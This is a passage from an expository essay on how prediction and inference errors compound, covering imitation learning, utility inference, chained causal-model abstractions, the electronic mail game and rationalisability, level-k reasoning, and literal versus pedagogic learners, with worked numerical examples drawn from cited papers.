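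According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), Ross and Bagnell showed that the error rate alone gives no tighter limit on behaviour cloning's loss. But in their example, a single demonstration is enough to copy the expert perfectly, so the error rate can make an expert seem harder to imitate than it is. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) extends the limit to tasks without a fixed end, where the discount factor determines how many steps effectively count (about 100 for a factor of 0.99).

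More recent work finds that the type of action matters a great deal. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes the problem as milder when both states and actions come from a fixed list. It cites a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that measuring training errors differently may keep performance from worsening as tasks get longer. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even with longer demonstrations. If a deviation grew by 10% per step, for example, one millimetre would become about 14 metres after 100 steps.

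Inferring a goal can help avoid this accumulation, because a machine with the right goal and a map can plan again from wherever a mistake leaves it. On the open five-by-five grid, one step in the wrong direction then adds only two steps to the route. But if the machine has inferred the wrong goal, planning again makes it reach the wrong place more reliably.

### Wrong predictions, wrong utilities and costly decisions

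An observer can mispredict an agent's acts, infer the wrong utility, or make bad decisions based on that utility. A small error of one kind doesn't guarantee a small error of another.

| Case | Error in predicted acts | Error in inferred utility | Loss from acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observer uses a β of 2 instead of 1 for every choice | None | Every gap is half its true size | None |
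| The observer ignores the forager's impatience | None in the choices observed | The berry ranks above the fruit | 6 out of 10 |
| The observer thinks a worker enjoys boring tasks | 1% | The goal is wrong | The worker may miss the goal |
| The observer swaps the utilities of two options worth 10 and 9.9 to an agent that always takes the better one | 100% | 0.1 for each option | 0.1 |

The zero loss in the top row holds only for choices among the person's own options. Suppose the observer has to decide whether to help when helping has a disutility of 0.7, measured correctly on the person's scale. If the observer infers a benefit of 0.5 when the true benefit is 1.0, they will wrongly decide not to help.

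Hong and colleagues measured errors in the reward parameter rather than the loss from acting on the inferred reward, because that loss depends on where someone later uses the reward. In some environments, even a tiny error can lead to a large loss. Suppose walking a lap of a circuit has a utility of −0.005 to a forager and resting has 0. With a β of 1, the forager walks 49.9% of the time. An observer who records 50.1% will infer a utility of +0.005 for each lap. A few unnecessary laps would hardly matter, but if a machine that maximised the inferred utility had time to lead the forager through 10,000 laps, the forager would lose 50 units of utility.

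## How errors grow when a model of an agent is itself modelled

Observers often build one model on top of another. An economist might simplify a detailed account of shoppers into a utility function, then simplify that function so a spreadsheet can handle it. An observer may also have to predict an agent who is predicting somebody else, such as a trader guessing what other traders expect. In both cases, an error in one model passes into the next, and whether it stays small depends on how sensitive the next model is to it.

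### Simplifying a model that is already simplified

Suppose a detailed model predicts that a forager will take a berry 75% of the time. A utility model puts the figure at 72%, and a rounded version of the utility model puts it at 70%. The two simplifications add errors of 3 and 2 percentage points, so the last model can't be more than 5 points away from the detailed one. In general, if each step i adds an error of at most eᵢ and no later step enlarges it, then after n steps

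total error ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

The total may be smaller, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

Some steps do enlarge earlier errors. Say a model gets a driver's reaction time wrong by 0.1 seconds, and a second model uses the reaction time to predict how far the car travels before the driver brakes. At 30 metres per second, the second prediction will be wrong by 3 metres, even if the second model is perfect. Let Lᵢ be the most by which step i can multiply a difference in its input. For three steps, the limit becomes

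total error ≤ e₃ + L₃e₂ + L₃L₂e₁

If each of three steps adds an error of 1, and the second and third steps can each double any earlier error, the total error can reach 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, compared with 3 without doubling.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern show in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) that the order of the steps can matter. They study causal models, which predict what would happen if someone changed a variable. To compare a detailed model with a simple one, they make a change in the detailed model and summarise the result, then make the matching change in the simple model and measure the distance between the two results. The simple model's error is the largest such distance.

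If a modeller summarises a system exactly and then approximates the summary with an error of at most α, the final error is also at most α. If the modeller instead approximates the detailed model with an error of at most α and then summarises the approximation exactly, the final error is at most kα, where k is the largest factor by which summarising can increase the difference between the detailed model and its approximation. Suppose a detailed model records how strongly a rat leans to the right, from −1 to 1, and the summary records only whether it turns left (0) or right (1). If the rat's leaning is 0.01 and the approximation gives −0.01, summarising turns a difference of 0.02 into a difference of 1, so k is at least 50.

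Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance to the modeller, but under some common measures, the total error from two successive simplifications can exceed the sum of their separate errors. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, give an example with two air conditioners that affect the temperature of a room. They simplify the model twice, first deleting the influence of one air conditioner and then that of the other. With both machines set to 100, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions is 0.22 for the first simplification and 0.39 for the second. Between the detailed model and the simplest one, it is 1.52, more than twice the sum.

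The detailed model gives a 39% chance that the temperature will be above its lowest value, while the simplest model gives about 1% (calculated from the paper's formulas, although the paper prints 0.01%). The second divergence reflects little of this gap because it weights each temperature by its probability in the middle model, which already gives high temperatures too little probability. Rischel and Weichwald also construct cases in which both steps have arbitrarily small divergences but the overall divergence is arbitrarily large.

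They show that the overall error is at most the sum of the errors at each step if the measure of error has two properties. First, the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C (the triangle inequality). Second, processing two predictions in the same way never moves them further apart. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which has both properties and reflects how easily someone who saw a result could tell which of two models had produced it. By this measure, the two simplifications of the air-conditioning model have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the overall error is 0.37, below their sum of 0.42.

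This covers chains of several approximate simplifications, whereas the two results from Beckers and colleagues each combine one approximation with one exact summary. Rischel and Weichwald argue that it also helps bound a model's distance from reality. If experiments show that a detailed model is close to reality, a modeller can add the error from simplifying it to find how far off the simplified model could be, without repeating the experiments. But the utility function fitted to the table-driven forager fails completely when the food moves, so any accurate simplification of it will fail too.

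### Predicting an agent that is predicting someone else

Suppose Ann's choice depends on what she expects Bob to do. An observer who wants to predict Ann needs to know what she expects. If she misjudges Bob, replacing her view of him with an accurate one would make the prediction of Ann worse. If Bob's choice also depends on what he expects Carol to do, the observer needs a model of Ann's model of Bob's model of Carol.

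We can number the agents from the far end of this chain. A level-0 agent predicts nobody, a level-1 agent predicts a level-0 agent, and so on. Let x be the act that a level-k agent really expects from the level below, and let y be the act that the observer thinks it expects. Let f be the agent's real way of responding to an expectation, and g the observer's model of it. The observer's error is the difference between f(x) and g(y), and

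|f(x) − g(y)| ≤ |f(x) − f(y)| + |f(y) − g(y)|

The first term on the right is the effect of the wrong expectation. If the agent's response changes by at most L times as much as its expectation does, this term is at most L times the error at the level below. The second term is the error in the observer's model of how the agent responds. If that is at most d, then

eₖ ≤ L × eₖ₋₁ + d

Applying this repeatedly from level 0 gives

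eₖ ≤ Lᵏ × e₀ + d × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

The table shows the limit on the error when d is 1 and the observer is exactly right about level 0.

| Level | L = 2/3 | L = 1 | L = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 4 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 5 | 13.2 |

If L is below 1, the limit never exceeds d / (1 − L), which is 3 when L is 2/3. If L is 1.5, the limit grows by about half at each further level and passes 100 at level 10.

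A well-known guessing game has an L of 2/3. Everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects an average of 50 picks 33.3, someone who expects the others to reason this way picks 22.2, and someone one level further on picks 14.8. If level-0 players really average 56 but the observer assumes they average 50, the real guesses at the next three levels are 37.3, 24.9 and 16.6, and the observer's error falls from 6 to 4.0, 2.7 and 1.8.

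Mistaking a player's level is more serious in this game. An observer who takes a level-3 player for a level-1 player predicts a guess of 33.3 instead of 14.8, an error of 18.5. Wrongly assuming a level-0 average of 50 causes an error of at most 14.8 at level 3, reached when the real average is 0 or 100.

Choices between two acts can be far more fragile. Suppose Ann gains 3 from going to a meeting if Bob goes too, loses 7 if she is there alone, and gets 0 for staying at home. If she thinks Bob will go with probability p, going is worth

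3p − 7(1 − p) = 10p − 7

so she goes only if p is above 0.7. If p is 0.71 and the observer estimates 0.69, the observer will wrongly predict that she stays at home. An error of 0.02 about her belief has become an error of 1 about her act. With figures closer to 0.7, an even smaller error would do the same, so no finite L covers every case. If Carol will go only if she is confident that Ann is going, the observer will probably be wrong about Carol too.

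When p is far from the threshold, the observer can misestimate it badly and still predict correctly, for example by estimating 0.75 when p is 0.95. The observer's predictions might therefore have low average distortion across many people while being wrong about everyone near the threshold.

If Ann's choices are noisy, her probability of going changes gradually with p instead of jumping. Under the logit model, it changes by at most 2.5β for each unit of change in p, so errors are certain to shrink along a chain of people like her only if β is below 0.4. But people with such a low β choose very erratically. With a β of 0.3, Ann would go only 71% of the time even if she were certain that Bob was going.

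### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that a prediction can depend on beliefs very far along such a chain. Strzalecki's *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (2014) describes a version with two generals whose enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak. A general who attacks a strong enemy loses 2, whatever the other does. If the enemy is weak, each general gains 1 if both attack, but a general who attacks alone loses 2. A general who holds back gets 0, so attacking a weak enemy is worthwhile only for a general who is more than two-thirds sure that the other will attack.

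Only the first general learns how strong the enemy is. If the enemy is weak, her computer emails the second general's computer, which automatically confirms. Her computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Suppose each email has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each general sees how many emails their own computer sent and then decides what to do.

1. If the first general's computer sent nothing, she knows that the enemy is strong, so she holds back.
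2. If the second general's computer received nothing, either the enemy is strong (probability 0.5) or the enemy is weak and the first email got lost (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). The enemy is therefore strong with probability 0.5/0.55, or 0.91, and he holds back.
3. If the first general's computer sent one email and got no reply, either the email got lost (0.1) or the reply did (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). There is a 0.1/0.19, or 53%, chance that her email got lost. In that case the second general received nothing and will hold back. She can be at most 47% sure that he will attack, so she holds back.
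4. If the second general's computer sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, there is again a 53% chance that this email got lost. The first general would then be in the position described in step 3, so he holds back too.

The same reasoning applies after any number of emails, so the generals never attack. More reliable email doesn't help, because a general's own last email is always slightly more likely to have got lost than the reply to it.

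Now suppose a public announcement tells both generals that the enemy is weak. This makes the enemy's weakness *common knowledge*, meaning that both generals know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. An attack by both is then a stable outcome, because neither general would gain by holding back alone. After twenty emails, the generals share many of these levels of knowledge. An observer who checked only those levels couldn't tell the email case from the announcement, and might predict an attack that rational generals would never make.

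More levels of shared knowledge don't necessarily make an attack more likely. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge" (2003)* adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and shows that they can coordinate if messages rarely fail. Suppose the mediator emails each general separately, and each email has a 10% chance of getting lost. A general who receives one is 90% sure that the other did too. If the other general attacks on receiving the email, this is enough to make attacking worthwhile, even though neither general gets confirmation.

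### Small changes in distant beliefs

An act is *rationalisable* if a rational player could choose it while believing that the others are rational, that they believe the same about each other, and so on. After the public announcement, attacking and holding back are both rationalisable. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) proves that in such cases a small change in beliefs can make any one of these acts the only rationalisable one, and that it remains so after further small changes. A change is small if it leaves the player's beliefs about the facts, about the others' beliefs, and so on almost the same for as many levels as one likes.

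Two email games illustrate this. In both, the enemy is usually weak, in which case attacking together gains each general 0.4 and attacking alone loses 0.6. A general must therefore be more than 60% sure that the other will attack for attacking to be worthwhile. Half of all emails get lost, so there is a two-thirds chance that a general's last unanswered email never arrived.

In one game, the enemy is either ordinary or too strong to attack. By the same reasoning as in the earlier game, both generals hold back after any number of emails. In the other game, the enemy is either ordinary or so weak that even attacking alone is worthwhile. The first general attacks if she knows the enemy is that weak. The second general attacks if he receives no email, because the enemy is then probably that weak. At every later stage, each general is at least two-thirds sure that the other will attack, so both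 attack. After twenty emails, the generals in the two games have the same beliefs about the enemy, about what the other general knows, and so on for many levels, but they hold back in the first game and attack in the second.

When several acts are rationalisable, economists often add a rule for choosing among them, such as predicting the outcome that is best for everyone. Weinstein and Yildiz show that the only predictions that survive every small change in beliefs are those that hold for every rationalisable act, so no such rule can add one. If a player has only one rationalisable act, small changes make no difference.

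The theorem assumes that for each act, there are possible facts that would make it the best choice whatever the others do. Penta (2013) argues in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* that this assumption is too demanding in many settings. For example, if it were common knowledge that a lone attack could never succeed, holding back would always be rationalisable, so no change in beliefs could make attacking the only rationalisable act. Wang (2026) studies in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* when a similar theorem holds in games that unfold over time.

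The result also depends on ignoring how likely the situation was beforehand. In both email games, the enemy had only an even chance of being the ordinary kind, whereas after a public announcement this is certain. According to Weinstein and Yildiz, researchers who also require these starting probabilities to be similar find that a nearby model can still make both generals hold back, but none can make both attack. An observer who knows how the agents got their information may therefore be able to rule out some of the alternatives.

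### People who reason only a few levels deep

Few people would reason through twenty levels of what others know about each other's knowledge. *Level-k* models assume that a level-0 player acts without reasoning about others, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on. At an L of 1.5, the observer's error can reach 2.5 when there are two levels to follow and 13.2 when there are five.

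We can apply this to the generals who lose 10% of their emails. Suppose level-0 generals always attack, regardless of what their computers show. Level-1 generals expect the other general to attack, so they attack whenever they know the enemy is weak. Level-2 generals attack only after enough emails to be sure that the other general also knows the enemy is weak. Each further level requires one more layer of knowledge about what the other general knows, but generals at every level attack eventually.

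*Cognitive hierarchy* models assume instead that players expect a mixture of lower levels. Suppose a general whose computer has sent two emails believes that at least 70% of generals are at level 0 or level 1. Generals at those levels attack once they know that the enemy is weak, so she should attack too, however many steps of reasoning she can do. Strzalecki proves that, under fairly general assumptions about what players believe about each other's levels, some finite number of emails is enough for generals of every level to attack. Heifetz and Kets (2018) likewise show in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* that robust rules for choosing among rationalisable acts do exist if some players can reason only to a limited depth.

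The observer then needs to know less about higher-order beliefs but more about how level-0 agents behave. If level-0 generals never attacked, a level-1 general would hold back too, and so would generals at every higher level.

Strzalecki cites an experiment on a version of the email game that the economist Colin Camerer described in 2003. People coordinated after receiving a certain number of messages, but that number rose as they repeated the game, until coordination became impossible. This fits the idea that people begin by reasoning a few levels deep and go further with experience, so limited reasoning better justifies ignoring distant beliefs when players are new to a game than when they are experienced.

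Strzalecki reports that models of limited reasoning have also explained other departures from standard theory, such as overbidding in auctions. But he cites two 2010 studies of settings where these models predict poorly, and other experiments in which people behaved differently in similar coordination games. An observer therefore can't assume that people always reason to the same depth.

### Mistaking an ordinary act for a lesson

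A mistake about depth can matter even with only one extra level of modelling. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) considers a machine that learns what a person wants by watching them. A *literal* person just acts on those wants. A *pedagogic* person knows the machine is learning and chooses actions partly to teach it, which requires a model of how a literal learner interprets those actions. A *literal* learner assumes the person is literal, and a *pedagogic* learner assumes the person is teaching.

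In their example, the learner knows that walking on the pavement is fine and has to find out whether walking on the grass is fine too. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to use either, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the learner starts with even odds and sees the person walk on the pavement. A literal learner concludes that the grass is fine with probability

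(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

A pedagogic learner puts the probability that the grass is fine at 0, because a teacher would have used fine grass. If the person was literal, the pedagogic learner has become certain on weak evidence. A literal learner is only less certain than it could have been if the person was pedagogic.

Milli and Dragan prove that the first mistake never turns out better than the second when the person and the learner share the same payoff. Writing U(person, learner) for that payoff, they show that

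U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The proof takes three steps:

1. The pedagogic learner makes the best possible response to a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal learner can't help.
2. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal learner as a literal person would.
3. The literal learner makes the best possible response to a literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic learner can't help.

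They also used data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved around grids with a goal worth 10 points. The grids had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points, which made eight possible combinations. People in the literal group earned points only for their own moves. People in the pedagogic group knew that someone else would watch their moves and then cross a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points as well. The simulated learners had to infer from the moves which colours were safe.

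As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with the literal group than the literal learner did with the pedagogic group. More surprisingly, the literal learner also did slightly better than the pedagogic learner with people who were trying to teach, although this difference wasn't significant. With simulated people who followed the model of teaching exactly, the pedagogic learner did better.

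One reason is that some people in the pedagogic group didn't behave like teachers. The teaching model fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. That fall is too small to explain the result with real people, who must also have departed from the model in other ways. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle, but it supports assuming that people are literal unless there is good evidence that they are teaching.

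The pedagogic learner did no better when given a model that predicted people's moves more accurately. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small example. Three people want A, of whom two do x and one does y. Six people want B, of whom two do y and four do z. One model matches these frequencies exactly. A second differs only in wrongly predicting that people who want B do y two thirds of the time and z one third. The accurate model gives the observed acts four times the probability that the second model does.

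But suppose the observer starts with even odds between A and B. Under the accurate model, someone who does y is equally likely to want either. Under the inaccurate model, they are twice as likely to want B, which matches the data, because two of the three people who did y wanted B. The inaccurate model does better only because its error offsets the wrong starting odds. If the observer started with the true odds of two to one in favour of B, the accurate model would give the right answer.
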